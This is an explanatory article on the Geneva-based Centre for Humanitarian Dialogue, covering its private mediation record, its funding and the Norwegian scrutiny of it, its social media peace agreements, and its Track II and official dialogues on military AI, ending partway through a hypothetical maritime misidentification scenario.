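# The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and unofficial diplomacy on AI and security

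## What is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, and how does its private diplomacy work?

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) is a private foundation in Geneva that mediates armed conflicts, mostly out of public view. Its formal name is the Henry Dunant Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, after the co-founder of the Red Cross. In 2025 its 348 staff ran 64 projects in more than 40 countries, according to its annual report for that year, *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace*. Most of the work concerns wars and local violence, from a rebellion in Senegal to gang killings in Colombia. A smaller part concerns technology and includes talks among Chinese, American and other experts and officials on the military use of AI.

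Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. In Track II, experts and former officials meet unofficially and cannot bind anyone. In Track 1.5, serving officials, usually acting in a personal capacity, join outside experts. The meeting HD convened in Beijing in 2025, where Chinese and American experts discussed collisions at sea, was Track II.

In private diplomacy, an organisation that is neither a state nor an intergovernmental body mediates and carries messages between conflict parties. "Private" refers to the go-between, and the people it brings together may well be official delegations. Two tools of private diplomacy recur in HD's work. A back-channel is a confidential line between adversaries that runs beside or in place of official contact, and that either side can deny. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as a notification,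 a hotline or a shared definition, that lowers the risk of one state misreading another.

### From a venue for talks to a mediator

Martin Griffiths, a British former diplomat who had also worked for UNICEF and Save the Children, helped launch HD in August 1999 and led it until July 2010. The founders intended it only as a discreet place where people could discuss humanitarian problems. Almost at once, however, HD became a mediator in Aceh, a province at the northern tip of Sumatra where separatists were fighting the Indonesian state, because the parties wanted help with the conflict itself. Under Griffiths, HD went on to work in the southern Philippines. It started the Oslo Forum, an annual retreat for mediators, with Norway's foreign ministry in 2003, and began its first project in China in 2008.

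Angelo Gnaedinger, HD's Middle East director and a former director-general of the International Committee of the Red Cross, filled in as head for eight months. David Harland, a New Zealand diplomat who had run the Europe and Latin America division of UN peacekeeping, took over in April 2011 and still leads HD. HD's early cases were mostly rebellions inside one country. By 2025, a third of its projects dealt with relations between states, and almost a quarter were "thematic", which covers digital conflict, climate and organised crime. Norway was by far the largest donor in the first decade but only the fourth largest in 2025, according to Zachrisen's (2026) interview with Harland for the Norwegian outlet Panorama Nyheter. HD has published an English translation of the interview.

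### A private mediation, step by step: Aceh

Mediation starts with contact, which is easier for a private body to arrange than for a foreign government. A government that receives a foreign envoy to discuss its rebels concedes that the rebellion is an international matter, while a meeting at a small foundation commits it to much less. The leaders of the Free Aceh Movement (GAM, from its Indonesian name) lived in exile in Sweden, and they and Indonesian government representatives could both go to Geneva.

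HD cannot summon anyone, so its role depends on the continuing consent of both sides. In Aceh, the two sides let it move from discussing humanitarian questions to the fighting itself, and in May 2000 they agreed to a "humanitarian pause".

Between meetings, the mediator carries messages from one side to the other. Each side can test an offer without putting its name to it, and can learn privately whether the other would refuse. Once the positions are close enough, the mediator helps the sides draft an agreement. In Aceh, the two sides signed a cessation of hostilities agreement in December 2002. It stopped most of the fighting but did not settle whether Aceh would remain part of Indonesia.

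The truce lasted about five months. In May 2003 the talks broke down, Jakarta declared martial law and the army went on the offensive. HD had helped to monitor the truce, but it had no troops, aid budget or sanctions to penalise either side for breaking it.

The last step is handing the process over to people with more authority. In Aceh, this happened through new talks after the tsunami of December 2004 devastated the province. In 2005 Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, brokered a settlement in Helsinki under which GAM gave up its demand for independence in exchange for self-government. Monitors from the European Union and from states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) then oversaw the settlement.

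Harland treats Aceh as the model for HD's later work. He told Zachrisen that HD tends "to do the early facilitation before things move into a public process", which others then complete. He added that the Aceh agreement probably saved thousands of lives. His published account goes from the 2002 truce to the 2005 Helsinki settlement without mentioning that the truce collapsed, which makes the handover look smoother than it was. HD did show that the two sides could negotiate and agree on written terms. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the Helsinki settlement, because the tsunami, the new mediator and GAM's retreat from independence all came afterwards.

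"Facilitation" is a contested word. Norwegian diplomats, HD's old partners, like to call themselves "only facilitators", people who arrange talks and leave the substance to the parties. In *Norwegian peace diplomacy*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Lien (2026) argues that they are mediators by the standards of research on the subject. The same doubt applies to the verbs HD uses to describe its work, because an organisation that proposes terms or advises one delegation has some influence over the outcome.

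### Legal status, board and money

HD is a non-profit foundation under Swiss law. In July 2015 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, granted it a special status with some privileges and immunities. This is unusual for a private body and is meant to help HD's mediators work. The city of Geneva lends HD its headquarters.

An independent board sets the centre's mission and general policy and oversees its programmes. It meets three times a year and has committees for operations, for audit and risk, and for nominations, pay and safeguarding. Joanne Liu, a former international president of Médecins Sans Frontières, chairs the board. The 2025 members included Karl Eikenberry, a former American general and ambassador, and two former foreign ministers of donor countries, Ine Eriksen Søreide of Norway and Margot Wallström of Sweden.

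HD's income in 2025 was CHF 46.1 million. Seven states gave core support, meaning money for the organisation as a whole: Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. HD also reports "significant support" from the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Canada, Australia and private donors. The Middle East and North Africa accounted for 20% of operational expenditure and French-speaking Africa for 16%. Digital conflict, which covers social media and cyber work as well as AI, accounted for 8% and the China programme for 4%, so the talks on AI are a small part of HD's spending.

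### The argument over discretion

Harland argues for secrecy, especially at the start, because enemies who denounce each other in public cannot risk being seen talking. HD kept its talks on disbanding the Basque armed group ETA out of the press for ten years, by his account, and announced the group's dissolution from its own building in 2018.

The secret Norwegian talks that led to the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), in which HD had no part, are a harsher example. Jan Egeland, who worked on them as a state secretary, recalled that the parties forbade the Norwegians to write anything down. Israelis were in prison for contact with the PLO, and Palestinians who met Israelis faced death threats. Foreign Minister Espen Barth Eide quoted Egeland in a March 2026 letter to parliament, Utenriksdepartementet's *Spørsmål knyttet til utenrikstjenesten*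 (2026). The secrecy also left the official record incomplete. According to the letter, more than thirty years later Norway's foreign ministry and National Archives were still trying to recover Oslo papers that another go-between, Terje Rød-Larsen, had kept in his private possession.

Working discreetly does not protect mediators from arrest. The Kyiv Post reported that Russian authorities arrested Laurent Vinatier, a French political scientist and HD adviser, at a restaurant in Moscow in June 2024. The Russian human rights group Memorial dates the arrest to 6 June in its entry on him, *Vinatier Laurent Claude Jean-Louis*, while other reports give 7 June. In October a court sentenced him to three years in a penal colony for gathering information on Russia's military activities without registering as a "foreign agent".

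Vinatier's guilty plea proves little. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia releases French political scientist in exchange for basketball player* (2026), he hoped for a lighter sentence, and the court used a procedure that did not require prosecutors to present evidence. He lost his appeal in February 2025 and later faced a second charge, of espionage. Vladimir Putin pardoned him, and Russia freed him on 8 January 2026 in exchange for Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player whom the United States wanted over alleged links to hackers.

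On the day of the exchange, Russia's security service, the FSB, repeated its claim that Vinatier had collected "military and military-technical information" as an HD employee (Caucasian Knot, 2026). HD had advised on contacts over the war in Ukraine, which requires asking questions about the war. A hostile prosecutor can call that intelligence-gathering, and immunities granted by Switzerland do not bind a Russian court. In the annual report, Harland cites the case as an example of the security risks his staff face.

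The case against discretion starts with the evidence of success, which comes largely from HD. It recorded 55 "valuable results" for 2025, and the breakdown follows the stages of a mediation fairly closely:

| What HD counted in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| First contact with conflict actors | 1 |
| New channels of communication | 4 |
| Rapprochements and trust-building | 11 |
| Mandates or consent to mediate | 2 |
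| Interim declarations or commitments | 17 |
| Agreements on reducing violence or on humanitarian access | 9 |
| Peace agreements or conflict management settlements | 11 |

Nine of the eleven peace agreements were local. Eighteen of the 55 results (the first four rows) concern access, trust and permission, which an outsider can hardly check. HD's contribution is hard to judge even when an agreement is public. Lebanon and Cyprus signed a maritime border deal in November 2025, and HD describes its advice to the Lebanese side as "vital". What would have happened without that advice is a matter of judgement, and HD has an interest in claiming credit. It does concede that much of the progress it lists is not its alone.

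HD's donors do not press for a much stricter test. The Norwegian government's *What do we achieve?*, a chapter on the results of its own peace diplomacy, argues that results must be measured on a finer scale than war or lasting peace. That is reasonable, since parties can wreck a well-run process, but it also means that almost any contact can count as progress. Both HD and its donors have reasons to want the work to look successful, and an organisation that lives on grants from a few governments cannot easily risk offending them. This does not show that a donor has steered an HD mediation, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone other than HD or the states that fund it.

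HD's answer is partly that it reports to donors and undergoes a financial audit every year. In 2025 its own support unit helped more than 40% of projects with monitoring and evaluation, and arranged peer reviews of some confidential ones. These checks may well improve the work, but the public does not see the findings. Harland also pointed to HD's record, telling Zachrisen that Norway's support had been "a very good and profitable investment" and citing Aceh, the Philippines, the end of ETA, the 2022 agreement that halted the war in northern Ethiopia's Tigray region, and the deal that reopened Ukraine's grain ports the same year.

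### HD in the Norwegian inquiry

He gave that interview because Norwegian politicians had begun to ask questions. Published files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late American sex offender, had exposed Epstein's contacts with prominent Norwegians. *Parliamentary watchdog throws a wide net* (Amland, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the oversight committee of Norway's parliament sent the foreign ministry 28 questions, some about aid money for organisations and think tanks. The organisation at the centre of the affair was the International Peace Institute in New York, which Rød-Larsen had led.

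HD came into it indirectly. The organisation had received more than a billion Norwegian kroner since 2000, which according to Zachrisen made it the largest recipient of the ministry's grants among international foundations, think tanks and research institutes. The ministry awarded some of that money without an open call for applications. In his letter, Barth Eide defends this practice in general terms, saying that the ministry skips the call when it judges that only one recipient has the network or position to do the job, and that some peace work has to stay confidential.

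Critics also objected to Norwegian politicians' seats on the board. Three senior politicians had held unpaid seats as private individuals: Søreide, Vidar Helgesen and, before 2021, Barth Eide. Søreide had failed to enter hers in the Storting's register of interests, which she called an oversight. In the March debate, Geir Pollestad of the Centre Party asked why former ministers sat "on the boards of Swiss foundations". The left-wing Red Party criticised the secrecy of such work and what it called "elite diplomacy".

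The complaints about HD concerned funding awarded without tender, overlapping roles and secrecy. Neither Zachrisen's article nor the minister's letter alleges that HD had any connection with Epstein, that it misspent Norwegian funds or that its board members profited. The letter mentions HD once, in a sentence about Søreide's unpaid seat.

The affair exposed a gap in the public accounts. Stortinget's *Samlet oversikt over tenketanker og utenrikspolitiske institutter med støtte fra UD*, a ministry overview of the think tanks and foreign policy institutes that the ministry funded from 2005 to 2025, lists the New York institute at NOK 116 million but omits HD. The reason may be classification, since Harland insists that HD is not a think tank, but anyone relying on the list would miss one of the ministry's largest grantees.

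Stortinget appointed a commission of inquiry on 15 April, and it first met on 5 May, according to Stortinget's *Commission of inquiry has its first meeting* (2026). Its main task is to examine the issues raised by the Epstein files, but its mandate also covers the state's relations with outside foundations and grants to international organisations, which is broad enough to include HD. That autumn, the oversight committee questioned foreign and aid ministers from two decades about their support for the New York institute, according to *‘Epstein hearings’ put Norway’s foreign ministry on trial* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

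## What has HD's digital work produced, and does HD use AI to make peace?

HD took up digital technology because conflicts had spread online, where its agreements did not reach. Two sides can stop shooting while their supporters go on circulating rumours, insults and pictures of the dead, any of which can help set off the next attack. In *Mediating in the digital age*, a post written with HD and two other organisations, Ramali (2021) noted that peace agreements rarely covered this kind of aggression. PeaceRep, a research programme on peace agreements, later looked at 2,144 agreements signed between 1990 and mid-2024. A quarter had provisions on media or communication, but only 14 mentioned social media.

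HD began this work in 2020, and its Digital Conflict directorate now has four programmes, which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue describes on its website:

- The social media programme negotiates limits on what conflict parties and public figures post. It also takes up conflict risks with the platforms and advises diplomats on disinformation.
- The cyber programme brings states together to agree on norms and confidence-building measures.
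- The AI and emerging technologies programme seeks international measures against the risks of AI in conflict, including military AI.
- The outer space programme tries to lower the risk of a conflict starting in orbit or spreading there.

Most of the published results are social media agreements, which HD has facilitated in Nigeria, Kosovo, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Thailand, Indonesia and Libya. Many are codes of conduct for election campaigns, so the signatories are often politicians competing for votes rather than armed enemies.

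### How a social media agreement works

The drafters first have to decide what to restrict. In an early HD article for mediators, Harlander and Morrison distinguished content from behaviour. A rule on content bans a type of post, such as hate speech, while a rule on behaviour bans a way of using the platform, such as running a network of accounts to manipulate a debate, regardless of what the individual posts contain.

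Conciliation Resources' *Including digital technologies in peace agreements* gives examples of both vague and specific wording. Parties may simply declare that social media should be a safe and responsible space, without committing to anything in particular. Thai parties went further before the 2023 election and agreed not to use coordinated accounts to spread harmful material with malicious intent. An agreement can also set up a body that meets regularly and handles complaints.

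Vague clauses are hard to enforce. The 2017 ceasefire in South Sudan forbade the parties to use social media "to foment ethnic or sectarian hatred", but the clause did not define hatred or identify the accounts it covered. HD's *Monitoring of Social Media Provisions in Peace Agreements* (2024) suggests a much narrower approach, such as searching for ten specific hate terms used by four specific accounts. HD wrote this brief after a planning exercise in January 2024 with the UN's mediation support unit and Build Up, a digital peacebuilding organisation.

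Under the brief's procedure, the monitoring body and the parties agree on definitions, choose the platforms that matter in the conflict and find out which data they can get. The monitors then collect posts, by hand or with software, and may also take reports from the parties or the public. They can grade each incident by its reach, its danger to the peace process and the offline harm it might cause to civilians. A minor incident may call for a joint response by the parties, while a serious one goes to senior political leaders. The parties normally sit on the monitoring body, as they often do in ceasefire monitoring.

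Monitors face difficult choices about which accounts to watch and whether to publish violations. If they watch only the signatories' official pages, they can tell who posted what, but they will miss proxies. As the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2023) and two partners pointed out after a workshop at RightsCon, a conference on digital rights, a party can keep violations off its own pages while paying influencers and marketing firms to post content that breaks the agreement. Publishing violations puts pressure on offenders but can endanger the monitors or derail the talks over a comparatively minor post. Handling violations privately protects the talks, but the public may conclude that nobody is doing anything.

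In the 2024 brief, HD and its partners conceded that they lacked a well-developed body of practical experience in monitoring such agreements. They also wrote that unclear aims and a lack of enforcement plans had made existing agreements less effective.

### Central Nigeria: the 2021 agreement

HD's best-known agreement concerns Bassa, a local government area in Nigeria's Plateau State. Rumours, derogatory language and graphic images had inflamed tensions among the Bache, Fulani and Irigwe communities. With European Union funding, HD brought together 36 youth representatives from the three groups for three months. They signed the agreement in Jos, the state capital, on 19 July 2021.

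According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *HD brokers landmark social media peace agreement in central Nigeria* (2021), the representatives raised awareness in their communities of how social media fed the conflict. They formed a network to identify local risks and developed their commitments from this. They promised to take concrete steps against harmful online behaviour and to act as "ambassadors" for better conduct. Daily Trust's *Fulani, Irigwe, Bache youths sign social media peace agreement* describes the same three months as training and does not mention bargaining. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a promise made at the end of a course is weaker evidence of mediation than a concession one side wins from another.

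The choice of signatories made sense. Joseph Lengmang, head of the state's peace-building agency, said at the ceremony that young people were at the forefront of both physical and virtual violence. But the 36 delegates could not bind everyone with a phone in the three communities. The agreement therefore set up a monitoring and dialogue body, which was to meet regularly, write reports and contact the platforms about violations, according to Conciliation Resources.

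There is little evidence that online behaviour changed. Haggai Phillip Sorongu, an Irigwe delegate, said at the signing ceremony that the programme had "drastically reduced the violent content in our social media space". He can only have been talking about the months of dialogue before it, and HD's announcement gives no count of posts to support his claim.

Lengmang, representing the state governor, proposed a different test. He said the agreement would have failed in its purpose if attacks followed in Bassa. Peoples Gazette's *Plateau Attacks* (2022) reported that Irigwe and Fulani representatives signed another pact a year later, in July 2022, this time to end attacks. By the governor's test, the social media agreement had not worked. That test was harsh, because young people can restrain their posts without being able to stop gunmen. The new pact also does not show whether they kept their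 promises online.

### Libya: a charter of digital ethics

In 2025, heads of Libyan media organisations, prominent journalists and influencers backed a charter of digital ethics that HD had facilitated. They committed to avoiding disinformation, hate speech and harassment, and one clause deals with the protection of women. HD called this "a rare success" in its annual report, which mentions no monitoring body and gives no figures on how the signatories have behaved since.

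Libyans had made similar promises before. In September 2019, thirty journalists, activists, academics and influencers agreed on ethical principles at a two-day seminar held by the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL, *Facilitated by UNMSIL, media professionals and social media influencers agree*, 2019). The October 2020 ceasefire, which HD says it helped to deliver, called for a halt to hate speech on websites and led to a sub-committee to follow this up. HD still needed a third text in 2025, which suggests that the first two had not solved the problem.

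The charter also leaves out some of the people responsible. *Digital Violence* (2025), a briefing by the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) and a Libyan partner, attributes online abuse of women to both state and non-state actors, who use it to silence activists and justify physical harm. The supporters HD lists are media figures and influencers, who can refuse to amplify a smear campaign but do not command the armed groups.

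### Kosovo: 152 violations of a signed code

There is much better data on Kosovo. On 3 September 2025, eight parties, five media outlets and ten civil society organisations signed a code of conduct for the October local elections. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *HD Secures Code of Conduct for Responsible Social Media Use* (2025) calls it HD's eighth such agreement worldwide. Politicians, officials, regulators, journalists and civil society groups had reviewed a draft at a roundtable, according to Democracy for Development's *Code of Conduct for the Responsible Use of social media* (2025). The parties agreed to use only official accounts, label paid advertising, correct false information and refrain from personal attacks. The code also forbids deepfakes and coordinated networks of fake supporters, but it has no penalties.

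Democracy for Development (D4D), a Kosovar institute, then monitored 14 municipalities with HD's support. D4D's *Monitoring the code of conduct on the responsible use of social media* (2025) reports that its five monitors recorded 152 violations of the code and of other ethical and legal standards. The governing party, Vetëvendosje, accounted for 58% of them, the Democratic Party of Kosovo for 13%, Alternativa for 6% and the Alliance for the Future of Kosovo for 5%. All four had signed the code. The Democratic League of Kosovo, which had not signed, accounted for 1%.

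The figures show that candidates of the signatory parties broke the code often and early, but not that signing made parties behave worse. Vetëvendosje had many candidates and very active local branches, and D4D did not publish the number of posts per party, so nobody can work out a rate of violations per post.

Violations fell as the vote approached. D4D counted 61 in the 12 days before the official campaign, 59 in the next 15 days and 32 in the last 14. The code may not be the cause, as D4D saw a similar fall in the 2021 local elections and suggests that politicians grow more careful under scrutiny. But the 2021 elections can't show whether violations would have fallen without a code, because HD and D4D had brokered one then too.

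The count also depends on a broad definition of a violation. D4D defines hate speech to include hostility based on political affiliation, and 70% of the cases were of that kind. D4D counted one mayoral candidate as in breach for describing a municipal debt of €57 million as "usury". Many voters would call that ordinary campaign rhetoric. D4D was also not a detached observer, since it had organised the signing with HD and signed the code itself.

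D4D also reports its results inconsistently. Its summary reports no violations in municipalities where ethnic minorities form the majority, but its chart shows 12 in North Mitrovica and three in Leposavic, both of which it lists as majority-Serb. Even so, D4D published the full code, the signatories and an unflattering result, which is more than outsiders have for Nigeria or Libya. Conciliation Resources argues that the early agreements show both the "utility and possibility" of negotiating restraint online. They do show that such restraint can be negotiated, but none of these three cases demonstrates that doing so is useful.

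### Cyber talks between states

HD's cyber work is closer to conventional diplomacy, and much less of it is public. The basic difficulty is attribution. When a power station or a bank goes offline, the victim may not know whether a state, a criminal group or a technical fault is responsible, and a government may retaliate against the wrong country. A communication channel lets officials ask before they act. Shared rules on which targets are off limits can also reduce such incidents.

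HD runs cyber dialogues in the Middle East, Asia and the Balkans. In talks that HD facilitated, senior cyber experts from China and India, two nuclear-armed neighbours with a disputed border, set up a study group on cybersecurity cooperation. The group produced recommendations, which were under "higher level review" when HD published its annual report for 2025. HD did not disclose in the report what the group recommended or who was reviewing it.

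A second dialogue went further on paper. States in a region that HD does not name agreed on a framework for protecting critical infrastructure and on guidelines for national assessments to protect satellite navigation systems such as GPS. Ships and aircraft navigate by these signals, and telephone networks and power grids use them to keep time, so jamming aimed at a military target can disrupt civilian services far away. National assessments are a modest first step because each state can examine its own weak points without showing them to a rival. HD has not reported whether any state has carried out an assessment.

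### Outer space and the Oslo Forum

In 2025, HD consulted leading space powers and launched a separate programme on outer space. It addresses accidents and misunderstandings, a problem similar to the one in cyberspace. An operator whose satellite suddenly fails may suspect an attack, and many satellites serve both armies and civilians. So far HD has reported consultations but no agreement.

The Oslo Forum, the annual retreat that HD runs with Norway, has also covered outer space. HD's website directs readers to a background paper on the subject in the forum's 2025 report, *Mediation in a Changing World*. More than 140 people from 52 countries attended that year, about a third of them senior officials from 30 governments. The 18 sessions dealt with wars, such as those in Ukraine and Sudan, and with wider trends. HD's annual report does not list the sessions or mention one on AI.

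The forum hosts private conversations and produces no agreements. It helps the digital work because it draws officials who would never attend a workshop on satellite security but may hear about the subject there. Some of the discussion reaches the public through the report and HD's podcast, *The Mediator's Studio*.

### Which AI and data tools does HD use?

HD's annual report for 2025 describes no AI system that drafts proposals, analyses negotiating positions or is otherwise used in an HD mediation. HD may use such tools privately, as many organisations do. The published evidence is about monitoring social media, and the only clear case of AI use is by D4D, HD's partner in Kosovo.

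| Tool or method | Input | Processing | Output | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikasa, a commercial monitoring platform, in Kosovo | Public posts, comments and reactions | Software collects, filters and classifies them | Counts of hostile comments by target | D4D's monitors | Used in 2025 |
| Reporting line from HD's monitoring bodies to Meta | Reports of dangerous posts | Meta checks them against its own rules | Removal, or no action | Meta | On trial in early 2024 |
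| Social media analysis as set out in HD's guidance | Posts from agreed platforms and accounts | People or software search for agreed terms and behaviour | A dashboard or log of incidents | The monitoring body, usually with the parties | Advice |

The advice includes *A Social Media Analysis Toolkit for Mediators and Peacebuilders*, which HD and Build Up made in 2021, and the 2024 brief. AI appears only as a prospect in the brief, where HD and its partners wrote that language-processing software was opening up ways to monitor harmful content at scale but had technical limits. A year earlier, in the article that followed RightsCon, HD and its partners had treated AI mainly as a threat, because it would give better tools to people who wanted to wreck an agreement.

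Automation was useful in Kosovo because five people could not have read all the comments in time to write weekly reports. Pikasa went through 64,308 comments on mayoral candidates during the campaign and flagged 1,903 (about 3%) as hate speech. Between 13 and 26 October, after the first round of voting, it flagged 4,424 of 75,032 (about 6%). The software also showed how the public talks to politicians, which a count of politicians' own posts would miss. Comments about the Serb List, the main party of Kosovo's Serbs, were the most hostile, with 20% flagged during the campaign.

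The apparent doubling of abuse after the first round may be real, but eight of the 14 municipalities were by then heading for a run-off between two candidates, which tends to intensify a contest. Democracy for Development (D4D) gives no error rate for the classifier. Such software can misclassify sarcasm, slang and quotation, and its error rate may differ between Serbian and Albanian. If so, a comparison between parties would partly measure the software's accuracy in each language. D4D bases its stated confidence in Pikasa largely on the company's own description of its experience and language coverage.

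Human review does not remove the problem. D4D says its lead monitor verified all findings before they entered the analysis. That is plausible for 152 violations, but much less so for thousands of flagged comments. A sensible test would have been to have two people independently label a random sample in each language, then compare their labels with the software's. Without a test like this, the software is useful for finding posts for a person to review, but its percentages are rough estimates.

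Confidentiality matters more when AI is used on the talks themselves rather than on public posts. A mediator who pastes a negotiator's fallback position into a commercial AI service creates a copy that the other side, a court or an intelligence agency might obtain. After Laurent Vinatier's imprisonment in Russia, HD also has reason to fear that a large store of data on armed groups could put its staff at risk. In the 2024 brief, HD and its partners listed encryption, access controls and legal advice on data protection among the things a monitoring body needs, even for material taken largely from social media.

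Trust is also a problem. Pikasa's customers include governments, and a rebel group might reasonably ask whether its enemy is one of them, who chose the search terms, and whether it can challenge a result. HD's guidance partly addresses these concerns by having the parties agree on definitions and accounts beforehand, and by giving them seats on the body that judges incidents. That arrangement reduces some of the speed that makes the software attractive, since two hostile delegations may take days to agree on what a single post means.

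## What has HD done in talks on AI and security?

### The draft Code of Conduct

HD's earliest AI project tested whether Chinese, American and other experts could agree on limits for weapons and other military systems that rely heavily on AI. The experts met in person and online for two years and produced a draft Code of Conduct. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) dates the draft to 2021, so the talks must have begun in about 2019.

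The participants were academics and former officials with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. According to HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, they came from the United States, China and "an international delegation from Europe and Latin America". HD does not name them or mention any serving officials, so this was a Track II process.

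Some of them had attended UN meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats at these meetings present their government's position, and any departure from it goes on the record as a concession made for nothing in return. HD wanted to get away from these public positions and see whether a discreet process could find common ground. A retired weapons designer can say in private which restriction a defence ministry might accept and which it would consider impossible to verify, although the ministry is free to disagree.

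HD also wanted to act before AI-enabled systems became too common for limits to be practical. It may already have been too late for at least one use. In HD's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Harland listed the selection of military targets with AI tools among the features of current conflicts.

HD explains who took part and why in its two web notices on the Code, but lists none of the restrictions, so readers can't tell whether the Code would keep AI out of nuclear command, require a person to approve each attack or set standards for testing. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the experts agreed that *considering* such restrictions could make the systems safer and reduce the likelihood of escalation, but they may still disagree about every restriction in the draft.

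In 2022 a working group of Chinese, American and international military experts met regularly to follow up on the draft. HD has not reported whether they revised it. The accounts of AI work in its 2024 and 2025 annual reports mention neither the Code nor the group.

### HD's channel between China and the United States

The working group is the clearest public evidence that HD has run talks on AI between great powers. It met while official contacts between Beijing and Washington were frozen. In August 2022 HD also brought together security experts, policymakers, and serving and former officers from the two countries to simulate a maritime crisis. The participants were closer to government than those in the talks on the Code, but HD does not mention AI in its account of the meeting.

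HD's closest work to AI and security in 2024 was a dialogue between American and Chinese experts on nuclear risks and maritime security. The experts focused on unintended escalation, in which a conflict starts or grows through error, misreading or speed without either side choosing it, and in particular on the risks from unmanned naval vessels. A captain might seize an unmanned vessel, assuming that nobody will go to war over a machine, while its owner regards the seizure as an attack on its navy. Such a vessel may use AI to steer or to identify other ships, but a remote operator can also control one without AI. HD does not specify which kind the experts discussed.

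In 2025, besides the Beijing workshop on collisions at sea, HD's China–US work covered military rivalry and the use of trade as a weapon, including trade in rare earths. HD also carried ideas about nuclear risks between the two sides before summits planned for 2026. HD's annual report for 2025 does not list AI as a topic of this work.

Much of HD's work between states is confidential, so AI may well have come up in talks that aren't public. However, HD's Chinese partner for AI talks with Europe, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has held its AI talks with Americans through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The public record supports the claim that HD convened Chinese and American experts on military AI up to 2022, but not that it hosts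 a standing US–China channel on AI.

### Exercises for officials

By 2024 HD was also working on AI with serving officials, initially in support of a process that governments had set up. The Netherlands and South Korea had launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. They organised five regional consultations before the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. HD led a one-day forecasting exercise before the four consultations held in person, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago. By HD's count, officials from more than 50 countries took part.

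In the exercises, participants discussed how they might respond to specific situations. In one, a state bought AI systems from abroad for surveillance and reconnaissance. Another involved military decisions made under high tension and with little time. A third dealt with police decision-support software that its developers had trained on public databases and synthetic (artificially generated) data. In *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, Afina (2024) wrote that the exercises gave participants insight into the policy issues and a range of practical responses.

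The regional consultations are the best-corroborated part of HD's AI work, because accounts from two other participants confirm that HD did the work and that officials attended. Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all five. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, co-organised the first with HD, and its *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024) reports that defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries took part. HD does not report that any government changed its position as a result. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) covers five more regional consultations held in 2025. HD's annual report for that year mentions no role in them.

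### Decision-support systems and the Structured Dialogue

HD's later talks have focused on AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), which analyse data and recommend options to military decision-makers. Such a system might combine radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted signals to estimate what an object is and suggest a response. Unlike a fully autonomous weapon, it leaves the decision to a person.

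That person is the main safeguard, but speed can weaken that safeguard. Participants in UN discussions on military AI in 2025 warned that faster decisions leave less time to deliberate and make it harder for commanders to understand why a system gave its advice, according to *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. An officer who has ninety seconds and no way to check the software's reasoning may formally be in control but do little more than approve its suggestion.

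HD's main forum on AI and security is the Structured Dialogue, a series of cross-regional meetings of military and foreign-ministry officials. The first was probably a 2024 meeting that HD described as a dialogue on "AI and International Security" among officials from "geopolitically diverse states". HD did not use the name Structured Dialogue at the time, but it called the next meeting the second. That meeting, held in Geneva in September 2025 with officials from 12 states, dealt with the risk of escalation from AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS). It is the latest that HD describes in its annual reports.

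HD says that the 12 states included some from the Gulf, Asia, Europe and Latin America, but it does not name them or say whether the officials spoke for their governments or in a personal capacity. It is therefore unclear whether the United States or China attended. If all 12 were medium-sized states, the meeting could help them form a common position but could not produce a commitment from either of the two leading AI powers. HD has reported no agreed text. The only effect it mentions is that issues from the meeting fed into regional discussions, including HD's talks between Chinese and European experts.

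### The China–Europe dialogues

HD started a China–Europe dialogue in 2022 to make up for a lack of communication on security. The core group initially planned to work on arms control, non-proliferation and missile technologies. In 2024 HD added a platform for AI, and by the end of 2025 it had held four AI dialogues with CISS. The participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities.

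The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) gives the fullest public account of any AI talks that HD has convened. The participants began by sorting the risks into four groups:

- **Technical vulnerabilities:** A system may be biased or opaque. An adversary may also feed it misleading inputs or corrupt its training data, which is known as data poisoning.
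- **Human factors:** Operators may trust a machine's advice over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. Faster decisions can make this worse.
- **Operational and contextual risks:** A system may malfunction or misread a real situation. Disinformation and deepfakes can heighten tensions at the same time.
- **Strategic instability:** AI may lower the threshold for using force and deepen mistrust between states.

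The experts then worked through a case at sea and a case on land. The land case was about who is accountable when AI-enabled weapons do unintended harm in a conflict zone. Participants wanted to separate technical design standards from operational policies. For example, a weapon might mistake an ambulance for a military truck. If its developers never tested it on ambulances, the design standard failed. If the developers warned that it was unreliable in towns and a commander used it in one anyway, the fault lies in the operational policy.

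### How a misidentified boat could cause a crisis

In the maritime case, an AI-DSS misidentifies a civilian vessel. The participants were concerned about poor training data, bias, automated decisions and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to communicate during an incident. CISS and HD published only this outline, but an incident of the kind might develop as follows:

1. **The software makes a mistake.** At night, a navy's AI-DSS detects a fishing boat in disputed waters with its transponder off. Its developers trained it mainly on warships and large merchant ships, and it labels the boat a probable military vessel. Before anyone deployed the system, the two sides could have compared methods of testing for bias and reliability, including tests on local fishing fleets.
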